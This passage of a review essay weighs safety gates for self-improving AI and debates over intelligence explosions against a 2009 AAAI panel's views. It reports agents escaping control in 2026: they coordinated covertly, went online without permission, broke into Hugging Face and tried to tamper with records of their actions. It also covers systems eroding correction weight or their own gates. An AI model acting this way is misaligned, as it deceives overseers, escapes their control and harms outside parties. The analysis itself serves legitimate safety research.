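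| Rule for accepting a change | Runs with at least one non-improvement accepted | Tasks solved at the end | Comparisons per run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Better on 8 random tasks | 76.5% | 75.8% | 320 |
| Also passes a test with a 5% error limit | 0% | 77.7% | 2,634 |
| Also passes a test within the shared budget | 0% | 77.7% | 2,848 |
| Reject everything | 0% | 47.2% | 0 |

Careful testing clearly helped here, but the shared budget brought no benefit over a fixed 5% limit for each test. The shared budget did reduce errors in other simulations. In one, the share of runs with a wrong acceptance fell from 3.95% to 0.15%. But nearly all the errors it prevented were acceptances of changes that had no effect, and it accepted an average of only 0.32 real improvements per run, compared with 1.30 for the fixed limit. It accepted fewer partly because of the betting rule. When each bet stakes a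 fifth of the money, the total tends to shrink in the long run unless the new version wins by more than about ten percentage points.

Wu and colleagues also trained an image classifier this way. The first change raised its accuracy by 11.9 percentage points in a test with 25,000 random comparisons, and the gate accepted it. The second had appeared to raise accuracy by 0.4 points during development, but the gain disappeared in the test and the gate rejected it. The procedure can therefore work in practice, though two decisions are too few to establish whether its error rate is as low as promised.

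The revised paper no longer counts some earlier experiments as certified improvements. In one of them, 25 pairs of training runs showed an average gain of 2.35 percentage points, but the statistical bound did not rule out a true loss of almost 80 points.

Stricter tests need more data, but the amount grows slowly. Suppose a change raises accuracy by one percentage point, and we want a 90% chance of accepting it. According to a formula in the paper, about 236,000 comparisons are enough for the first test and about 631,000 for the thousandth. If the number of comparisons per test is capped instead, the system will eventually stop accepting changes in a broad class of cases. The paper's bound on when this happens is far too large to be useful in practice.

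### Changes that destroy the ability to learn

A system can also change itself in ways that make its test results less informative. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) describes this happening when a system keeps widening the range of rules it can choose from.

Suppose a system sorts numbers between −1 and 1 into two classes by the sign of a polynomial. With a polynomial of degree d, it can label any d + 1 numbers in every possible way. If it has 20 training examples and keeps raising the degree because the fit improves, it will fit them perfectly by degree 19. It would have done so even if somebody had labelled the examples by flipping a coin, so the fit is no longer evidence of how well the system will classify new examples.

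The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of a family of rules is the largest number of examples that the family can label in every possible way. In classical learning theory, a finite amount of data is enough to learn reliably, whatever the distribution of examples, if and only if this dimension is finite. Wang and colleagues apply this result to the family of all the rules that a system could reach by modifying itself. The guarantee still holds under self-modification if and only if that whole family has a finite VC dimension.

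Limiting each version separately isn't enough. Even if each version can use only one rule, and so has a VC dimension of zero, the versions together might include every possible rule.

They propose a gate with two conditions. First, the new version must use only rules from a family chosen in advance, whose VC dimension has a fixed limit. Second, its error on a separate validation set must be lower than the current version's by at least 2ε + τ. Here ε is the largest gap between validation error and true error for any rule in the family, which learning theory can bound with high probability, and τ is a safety margin. The two versions' validation errors can mislead by at most ε each, so

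true error of new version ≤ true error of current version − τ

Each accepted change therefore lowers the true error by at least τ. If the error starts at 30%, the best rule in the family has an error of 10%, and τ is one percentage point, the system can accept at most 20 changes. It can use the same validation set for all of them, because ε covers the whole family at once.

The paper contains no experiments. Its theorems assume that all the data come from one fixed distribution and that the system modifies one kind of component at a time. Wang and colleagues' proof that a system will destroy its ability to learn also assumes that the system values a larger family of rules for its own sake. Real systems might value one only indirectly.

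A more basic limitation is that the guarantees must hold for every distribution, including the worst. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that modern neural networks often generalise well even though they have enough capacity to memorise their training data. A system that exceeds the paper's limit therefore loses this guarantee, but may still learn well.

Both conditions also depend on a gate that the system can't weaken. If the system is allowed to modify the gate, something else has to check those modifications, and Wang and colleagues don't claim to have solved this regress.

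In a later paper, *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026) consider a system that learns from both task rewards and human corrections. If each update halves the weight the system gives to corrections, then after ten updates a correction has about a thousandth of its original effect. The system may still pass every test of its present behaviour. To test for this loss directly, they suggest giving the system a fixed set of corrections and measuring how much it changes.

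### Whether verifiers can do what classifiers cannot

Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, argues that the problem is using statistical gates at all. For an endless series of proposed changes, let δₙ be the chance that the gate accepts the n-th change if it is unsafe, and aₙ the chance that the gate accepts it if it is safe. Scrivens requires the sum of the δₙ to be finite, so that the total risk is bounded, and the sum of the aₙ to be infinite, so that the system never stops accepting safe changes.

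A classifier, in this argument, looks at some features of a change and predicts whether it is safe. Scrivens assumes that safe and unsafe changes overlap, so that any set of features that safe changes sometimes have, unsafe ones sometimes have too. A standard inequality then gives

aₙ ≤ C × δₙ^β

where β is less than 1, and the two constants depend on how much the safe and unsafe changes overlap. If the features follow two bell curves whose centres are one standard deviation apart, we can take C = 2.72 and β = 2/3. Reducing the risk by a factor of 1,000 then lowers the limit on accepting safe changes by a factor of 100.

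If the permitted risk of the n-th change is 0.01/n², the total permitted risk is about 1.6%, and by the inequality the sum of the aₙ is less than 0.46. Even if every proposal is safe, the gate will accept fewer than one on average, however long it runs. Scrivens proves that the sum of the aₙ is finite whenever the risk falls at least as fast as 1/nᵖ for some p greater than 1, as long as the overlap is large enough.

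The impossibility result has an exception when the risks δₙ fall more slowly but still have a finite sum. If δₙ = 1/(n (ln n)²), for example, the best classifier for the two bell curves satisfies both requirements. Progress is still very slow, though. If a system considers a million changes and the δₙ may add up to at most 1, no classifier for these bell curves can accept more than about 87 safe changes on average, whatever the schedule.

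Scrivens compares this with a verifier that would accept 500,000. The verifier starts from a controller already shown to be safe with some margin. Suppose a robot's controller keeps it at least 50 centimetres from every obstacle in a list of scenarios, and changing the controller's parameters by one unit moves the robot's path by at most 10 centimetres. Then every change of less than five units is safe. In general, if m is the margin and L is the most that behaviour can change per unit of parameter change, the verifier accepts every change within a distance of m/L from the original parameters. It never accepts an unsafe change, as long as m and L are correct.

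### The GPT-2 test

Scrivens tried this on GPT-2, with 147,456 adjustable parameters added. A changed model counted as safe if its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, stayed below 32.6, twice the original 16.3. Scrivens estimated L from 100 random directions and multiplied the result by five to be cautious.

All 50 random changes inside the safe distance passed. By the 3/n rule, this supports a failure rate below about 6% for random changes. It doesn't rule out failures, because L is an estimate and random directions are unlikely to include the worst one. The test was also easy, because Scrivens capped the safe distance at 2.53 when the formula m/L gave about 97, and only 8 of 100 changes beyond the cap were unsafe. Low perplexity also has little to do with whether a model is dangerous.

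For smaller systems, with up to 17,408 parameters, Scrivens reports calculated values of L instead of estimates.

### Where the safe region comes from

The comparison is uneven because the verifier starts with a known safe region, while the theorem's assumptions rule one out for the classifier. A classifier could also use the rule "accept if the change is smaller than five units", with distance from the original as its feature. But no unsafe change is that small, so the theorem wouldn't apply, because it assumes that safe and unsafe changes overlap everywhere. The result therefore compares a gate that has a proof about some region with one that doesn't.

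The limit of 87 also assumes weak evidence. If the two bell curves were four standard deviations apart instead of one, the limit would be about 226,000. If the curves overlap only because of chance in the test results, running 16 times as many tests would separate them this far. But more tests of the same kind won't reveal a fault that appears only on inputs nobody thought to try, and a proof has an advantage in that case.

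The 500,000 changes the verifier accepted are safe, but they don't amount to 500,000 improvements. Each is measured from the same starting point, and all of them stay within the same small region. If each change became the new starting point and they all went in the same direction, steps of half a unit would bring the robot's controller to the edge of its region after ten changes.

Moving the centre of the region doesn't help by itself. After a move of two units, the guaranteed margin shrinks from 50 to 30 centimetres, so the new safe distance is three units and the new region lies entirely inside the old one. Going further requires measuring the new controller's margin in every scenario again. That is feasible for a robot with a list of simulated scenarios, and Scrivens cites experiments with chains of such regions. For a language model, someone would first have to define a margin for whatever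 makes it dangerous.

Such measurements would also have to be frequent. Using a formula for L instead of an estimate, Scrivens calculates that the safe region has room for about 3.5 training steps for a model of GPT-2's size, and 2.3 for a model with seven billion parameters.

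## How the 2009 assessment compares with later takeoff debates

How often anyone would have to repeat those measurements depends on how fast AI systems can improve their successors. The 2009 panel doubted that this improvement would become a runaway process, but published no argument for its doubts. A more detailed debate had started a few months before the panel met. By 2026 researchers had models and measurements to argue over, and two panel members had put their names to a paper that treats an intelligence explosion as a serious possibility.

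### What a runaway would require

Late in 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated takeoff on the blog Overcoming Bias. Yudkowsky thought a single project's AI might go from below human level to far above it within weeks or hours. For that to happen, each improvement would have to make the system enough better at finding the next one to more than offset the added difficulty of finding it. The project would also have to outpace everyone else put together.

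Hanson thought this second condition very unlikely. In his view, intelligence consists of many small skills and pieces of knowledge, which firms develop separately and then trade or copy, so no single insight lets one project get far ahead of the others. He did think growth could become extremely fast, but he expected most of the world to speed up together. The farming economy doubled about every 900 years and the industrial economy about every 15, and after another jump of that kind the world economy might double every week to month.

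The philosopher David Chalmers turned Good's argument into explicit premises in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). The crucial premise is that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If a machine 10% more intelligent than its designer can build one 10% more intelligent than itself, and the pattern continues, the fiftieth machine is 117 times as intelligent as the original designer. The premise rules out a series in which each gain is half the last, which Good's premises allowed. But Chalmers had no measurements showing that it is true.

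In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom put the question as a fraction:

rate of improvement = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the quality-weighted effort put into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Once the AI does most of the work of improving itself, optimisation power rises with its intelligence. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence then grows exponentially, and if recalcitrance falls, it grows faster still. But intelligence has no natural unit, so whether recalcitrance is rising depends on the scale one picks. For example, if each doubling of computing power adds the same number of points to a chess program's rating, exponential growth in computing power produces linear growth in rating.

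Paul Christiano's *Takeoff speeds* (2018) avoided the problem by measuring world output instead. Takeoff is "slow" if output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. At 3% growth, doubling takes 23 years. Christiano expected a slow takeoff because many groups are trying to build useful AI, so a slightly worse version of any powerful system should come first and already be changing the world. An abrupt takeoff would require AI to be nearly useless for research until somebody added a missing ingredient. A slow takeoff would still bring rapid change, and AI would transform the economy earlier than in a fast one, while systems are still weaker.

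Tom Davidson's 2023 compute-based model estimates how long it would take to go from AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that can do all of them. According to *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, the model covers partial automation, hardware research and growing spending on compute. Suppose full automation needs 10,000 times as much effective compute (computing power multiplied by software efficiency) as 20% automation. The transition takes four years if effective compute grows tenfold a year, but two if partial automation raises that growth to a hundredfold a year. A fast takeoff therefore needs a small gap in effective compute or a large speed-up from partial automation. Davidson gave about even odds that the transition would take less than three years.

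### Ideas that get harder to find

David Thorstad answered Chalmers and Bostrom in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). The hypothesis requires growth in AI's intelligence to keep accelerating until AI is far beyond people. Thorstad thought this needed much stronger evidence than anyone had offered. Ideas get harder to find. Doubling the density of computer chips, for example, takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. One slow step can also hold up all the others, and large increases in computing power have often produced only modest gains in performance.

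The chip figures also show why harder ideas don't settle the matter. Between 1971 and 2014 chip density doubled roughly every two years, or about 21 times, while research effort doubled just over four times. Each doubling of effort therefore still bought about five doublings of density. If the chips had been doing the research, and twice the density had meant twice the researchers, the workforce would have grown faster than the problems got harder. (The real researchers also had ever more equipment, so this overstates what labour alone achieved.)

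Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson made the same comparison for AI software in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They assumed that AI can already do every task in AI research and that the stock of chips stays fixed, so that only software improves. Suppose one AI system writes one research paper a month, and two papers double its efficiency. After two months the same chips can run two systems. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two systems need three months, and progress slows. If it takes three papers, they need a month and a half, and progress speeds up.

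### The returns to research effort

The returns to research effort, r, are the number of times software doubles in quality when cumulative research effort doubles once. Write S for software quality and E for cumulative effort. Then

S ∝ Eʳ, or equivalently E ∝ S^(1/r)

Because compute is fixed and AI does all the research, twice the software quality means twice the automated workforce. The effort added each month is therefore proportional to S. Software's growth rate is proportional to the growth rate of E, which is the effort added each month divided by the effort so far:

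growth rate of S ∝ S / E ∝ S^(1 − 1/r)

So each doubling of software quality multiplies the pace of progress by 2^(1 − 1/r). The table shows what happens if the first doubling takes 30 days.

| r | Pace after each doubling | Days taken by the first five doublings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.7 | × 0.74 | 30, 40, 54, 73, 98 |
| 1 | × 1 | 30, 30, 30, 30, 30 |
| 1.5 | × 1.26 | 30, 24, 19, 15, 12 |
| 3 | × 1.59 | 30, 19, 12, 7.5, 4.7 |

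Progress keeps accelerating if r stays above 1. If r is below 1, progress slows, but the gains can still be dramatic. In the first row, software becomes 32 times better in under ten months.

To estimate r before AI does all the research, one can compare how fast software has improved with how fast human research effort has grown. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) does this for three areas of AI, using the number of published papers as a proxy for effort. Its central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9, but the uncertainty is wide. The 90% interval for computer vision is 0.73 to 2.09, and only the interval for language models lies entirely above 1.

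Ho and Whitfill point out that paper counts are a poor measure of effort. Language models rely on residual connections, a technique that came largely from computer vision, so a count of language papers leaves out some of the work that led to these models. Ho and Whitfill also doubt that a model built for economies growing by a few percent a year applies when the workforce grows by orders of magnitude.

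### Whether research can do without more compute

Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and every historical estimate of r comes from years when their computing power was growing rapidly. Forethought's best guess for r was between 1 and 4 before correcting for this growth and between 0.5 and 2 afterwards. Ho and Whitfill tried a larger correction. If compute accounts for two thirds of research input and labour for one third, as the division of spending at AI companies suggests, then r for labour alone is a third of the measured figure. This reduces the measured range of 1.2 to 1.9 to between 0.4 and 0.6.

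The correction assumes that extra labour can partly make up for missing compute. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tested how far it can, using data on how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their resources between labour and compute from 2014 to 2024, as compute became much cheaper relative to wages. They estimated the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily a company swaps one input for the other as prices change. Plentiful labour can make up for fixed compute if the elasticity is above 1, but compute eventually limits progress if it is below 1.

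In their first model, the elasticity is 2.58, so an explosion looks possible. Their second model assumes that useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models. On that assumption, near-frontier experiments became more expensive relative to wages, and the elasticity is −0.10. This elasticity cannot be negative, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

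Neither result deserves much weight. Whitfill and Wu had 27 data points. They also had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company used a third as much compute for research as for training every year. In the second model, this assumption fixes the number of frontier experiments in advance, although that number is one of the two inputs whose effect they wanted to measure. They acknowledge that the estimate could be badly wrong as a result.

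A bottleneck can also leave room for much faster progress. Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* works through a formula that sceptics might use, with an elasticity of about 0.83. Under this formula, even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers could make software progress only about 30 times faster than today. That limit rules out endless acceleration, but it would still allow a year's progress at today's pace in about 12 days.

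### Efficiency, capability and the time each round takes

The formula with r treats more researchers and better researchers as interchangeable. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that this implies that enough first-year students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of the first GPT models. His model separates capability, the share of research tasks AI can do at all, from efficiency, the amount of work a unit of compute does on those tasks.

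An intelligence explosion needs both efficiency and capability to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, people become the bottleneck on the tasks AI can't do. If only capability improves, a fixed amount of compute has to cover more and more tasks. Each has its own version of r, and both must exceed 1.

For efficiency, Tadepalli divides the growth rate of software efficiency by that of research staff, which gives 0.92/0.86, or 1.07. For capability, he uses data from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, on the length of tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person. Since 2023 that length has doubled about every 131 days. Given how METR's tasks are spread over different lengths, each doubling would automate about 60% of the work that still needs people. If 40% of the work needs people now, 16% would after one doubling and about 6% after two. After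 adjusting for the part of this trend that comes from extra compute, he gets 3.45 for the capability version of r.

Both figures are uncertain, so Tadepalli drew the inputs at random 200,000 times from ranges that cover the published evidence. An explosion occurred in 49% of the draws, and in another 37% slow efficiency progress alone prevented one. He warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on how he chose the ranges. The model also leaves out the compute needed for experiments and training, so it can't be used to answer Whitfill and Wu's question. Its most useful result is that the rate of efficiency progress is important to measure, since explosions occurred in none of the fifth of draws where it was slowest and in 85% of the fifth where it was fastest.

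Time may be a tighter limit than either. When r is above 1, the formula fits infinitely many doublings into a finite period. In Eth and Davidson's example of a runaway, the first doubling takes two months, each later one takes three quarters as long as the last, and the twentieth takes about six hours. Ord (2026) shows in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that growth can approach infinity by a fixed date only if the time for one round of improvement shrinks towards zero. That can't happen if training and testing each new system always takes at least a week. Growth might still be faster than exponential, since each round could bring a larger gain. A minimum training time therefore supports the prediction that there will be no singularity, but not the prediction that there will be no explosion.

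### Two panel members in 2026

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) brought much of this work together in September. Only two of its 22 authors are on AAAI's list of participants in the 2009 panel: Eric Horvitz, who convened and co-chaired it, and Sheila McIlraith. The overlap makes the comparison unusually direct, though it isn't evidence of what the other 23 panel members now think.

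| | Horvitz and Selman, 2009 | Chan and colleagues, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Likelihood of an explosion | low, with no period or probability | possible, perhaps soon, with no probability |
| Evidence | a review of earlier writing, but no published argument | estimates of r, company data, and a list of what nobody has measured |
| Large-scale loss of control | overall scepticism | an extreme risk, with human extinction as the worst case |
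| Action | reassure the public, turn to shorter-term problems, study verification | make companies report on automation, develop ways to slow it, prepare for the effects |

Chan and colleagues estimate that if AI matched expert researchers at today's running costs, OpenAI's computers alone could do the work of 2 million to 200 million such researchers. They calculate that if r stays at its estimated level and nothing else slows progress, progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half after full automation.

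That calculation assumes that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times faster. This is odd, because researchers who work at the same time usually duplicate some of each other's work, and both Ord and Tadepalli rule out such a value. With the same r of about 1.39, the simpler formula above gives about two years. The difference is small compared with the uncertainty about compute, for which Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed. They also say that automation has not yet raised productivity enough to set off an explosion, though they think newer systems are probably getting close.

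The 2009 panel could consider loss of control only as fiction or theory, but participants in later debates could cite an actual event. In 2026 OpenAI gave about 1,200 internal agents cybersecurity tests to complete separately. The agents coordinated through an improvised message board, got onto the internet without permission, broke into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to tamper with the records of their actions. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which they run without people knowing.

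The recommendations have changed just as much. AAAI's *Report from the Panel Chairs* records that the panel was supposed to consider policies that might constrain autonomous systems, but the interim report proposed none. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring outside evaluation of AI systems before companies use them internally, and to develop ways to pause particular research workloads. They use "verification" to mean checking that companies and countries keep to an agreement. They don't mention research on proofs about what a system can do, which the panel singled out.

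### What companies and forecasters saw in 2026

Most of the new evidence comes from the companies themselves. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the share of published research results that AI could reproduce on one benchmark rose from about 20% in 2024 to nearly all of them fifteen months later. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for its own work, which show that AI wrote over 80% of the company's approved code by May 2026, up from a few percent in January 2025. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March to 26% in August.

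OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. But people stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and agents did very little high-level planning. OpenAI expects overall progress to speed up by less than these numbers suggest, because the tasks that are hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' time. Researchers also ran more experiments than ever, partly because they had more compute.

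Such figures are hard to convert into a pace of progress. Anthropic estimated that doubling the overall pace would take a roughly fortyfold productivity gain, about ten times the one it had observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* offers a guess of fivefold. Ho and Whitfill's weights, in which labour counts for a third of research input, imply eightfold. The observed gain is uncertain too. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found its conclusion about automated research inadequately supported, partly because the staff survey behind it was small and people are bad at judging how much AI speeds them up.

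Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* measures progress directly and finds that the best score on its index of capabilities rose almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two. The speedup began in April 2024, long before AI wrote most of Anthropic's code and around when models trained to reason at length arrived. A new training method therefore seems a better explanation than automated research.

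Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI had not significantly sped up its own progress. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, AI wrote most of the company's production code, but the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. In late November The News International quoted Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, calling recursive self-improvement a major factor in recent gains. Both could be true if new ideas are getting harder to find and AI's contribution is making up for that. The index is better evidence about pace than a remark in an interview because it was measured over time, though it may miss a change that began after October.

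In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026, the AI Futures Project instead moved its forecast earlier, judging that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slow development. Even the forecaster who expected it soonest had previously given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The main reason for the change was an estimate that AI was already speeding up research at one lab. Anthropic, Redwood Research and METR disagree about how to measure that speedup.

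Some people inside the companies wanted to slow down. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist and another of Chan's co-authors, called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules. OpenAI's experience suggests a partial slowdown is hard to achieve. When it restricted work on its most capable model in August, the computing power that model used for one kind of training fell by 59% in a week. But researchers moved most of the freed chips to other models, and total use barely changed.

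### The sceptics' best case

Thorstad wrote before most of these measurements existed, and a sceptic can now use them. By Ho and Whitfill's figures, OpenAI's spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold a year after late 2022, and its staff about 2.3-fold. If compute gets two thirds of the weight and labour one third, research input grew roughly threefold a year. The efficiency of training language models improved about threefold a year over the same period. So it took about three times as much research input each year to keep software improving at a constant rate, which puts r at about 0.96. If compute stops growing, research input can grow only through labour, with its one-third weight, and r falls to about 0.3. At that value, each doubling of software quality would take roughly five times as long as the one before.

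Google's steady index fits this account well. AI took over most of the coding without changing the pace, as one would expect if coding had never been the main constraint. Training runs still take months, and people still decide what to work on. The higher estimates of r rely on paper counts, which even the people who made them distrust.

This is a strong case against endless acceleration on a fixed stock of chips, stronger than anything the panel published. But it assumes that automated researchers would use compute the way people have. If they chose experiments much better, or learned more from small ones, labour would count for more than a third, and nobody has run the experiments needed to find out. The stock of chips won't stay fixed either. The workforce would also jump in size at the moment of full automation, which could make progress very fast for a while even if it then slows. The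 case makes an explosion less likely, but it doesn't justify the panel's "overall comfort".

### Which 2009 claims held

The panel's warning about malicious use has held up best. Horvitz and Selman recommended work on security, cryptography and intrusion detection before there was any evidence of such attacks. In November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. The panel had worried about malware that would study its victims over time and then act in secret, whereas the agency described familiar attacks that had become faster, cheaper and more persistent.

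The panel was also right that people and machines would need to pass work back and forth smoothly. OpenAI's researchers do this every day when they step in to steer an agent through a long task.

The 2009 panel described AI as a field of "relatively graceful" progress, which was fair then but is no longer true. Its advice to tell the public that radical outcomes were unlikely has aged worst, because it applied a judgement about the field at the time to the long term. The panel's scepticism about losing control has partly failed. Agents have escaped their operators' control on a small scale, but the panel doubted that control would be lost on a large scale, and that hasn't happened.

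The central claim, that an intelligence explosion is unlikely, remains untested. No explosion had happened by December 2026, but the claim gives no time frame, so each year without an explosion is only slight evidence for it.

Some panel members had asked for a better definition of "intelligence explosion". Chan and colleagues define it as AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less, but leave a more precise definition to future work. Their version can still be tested. If AI does all the research at a company for several years and the company's capability index keeps rising at the same rate as before, the sceptics will have been right.
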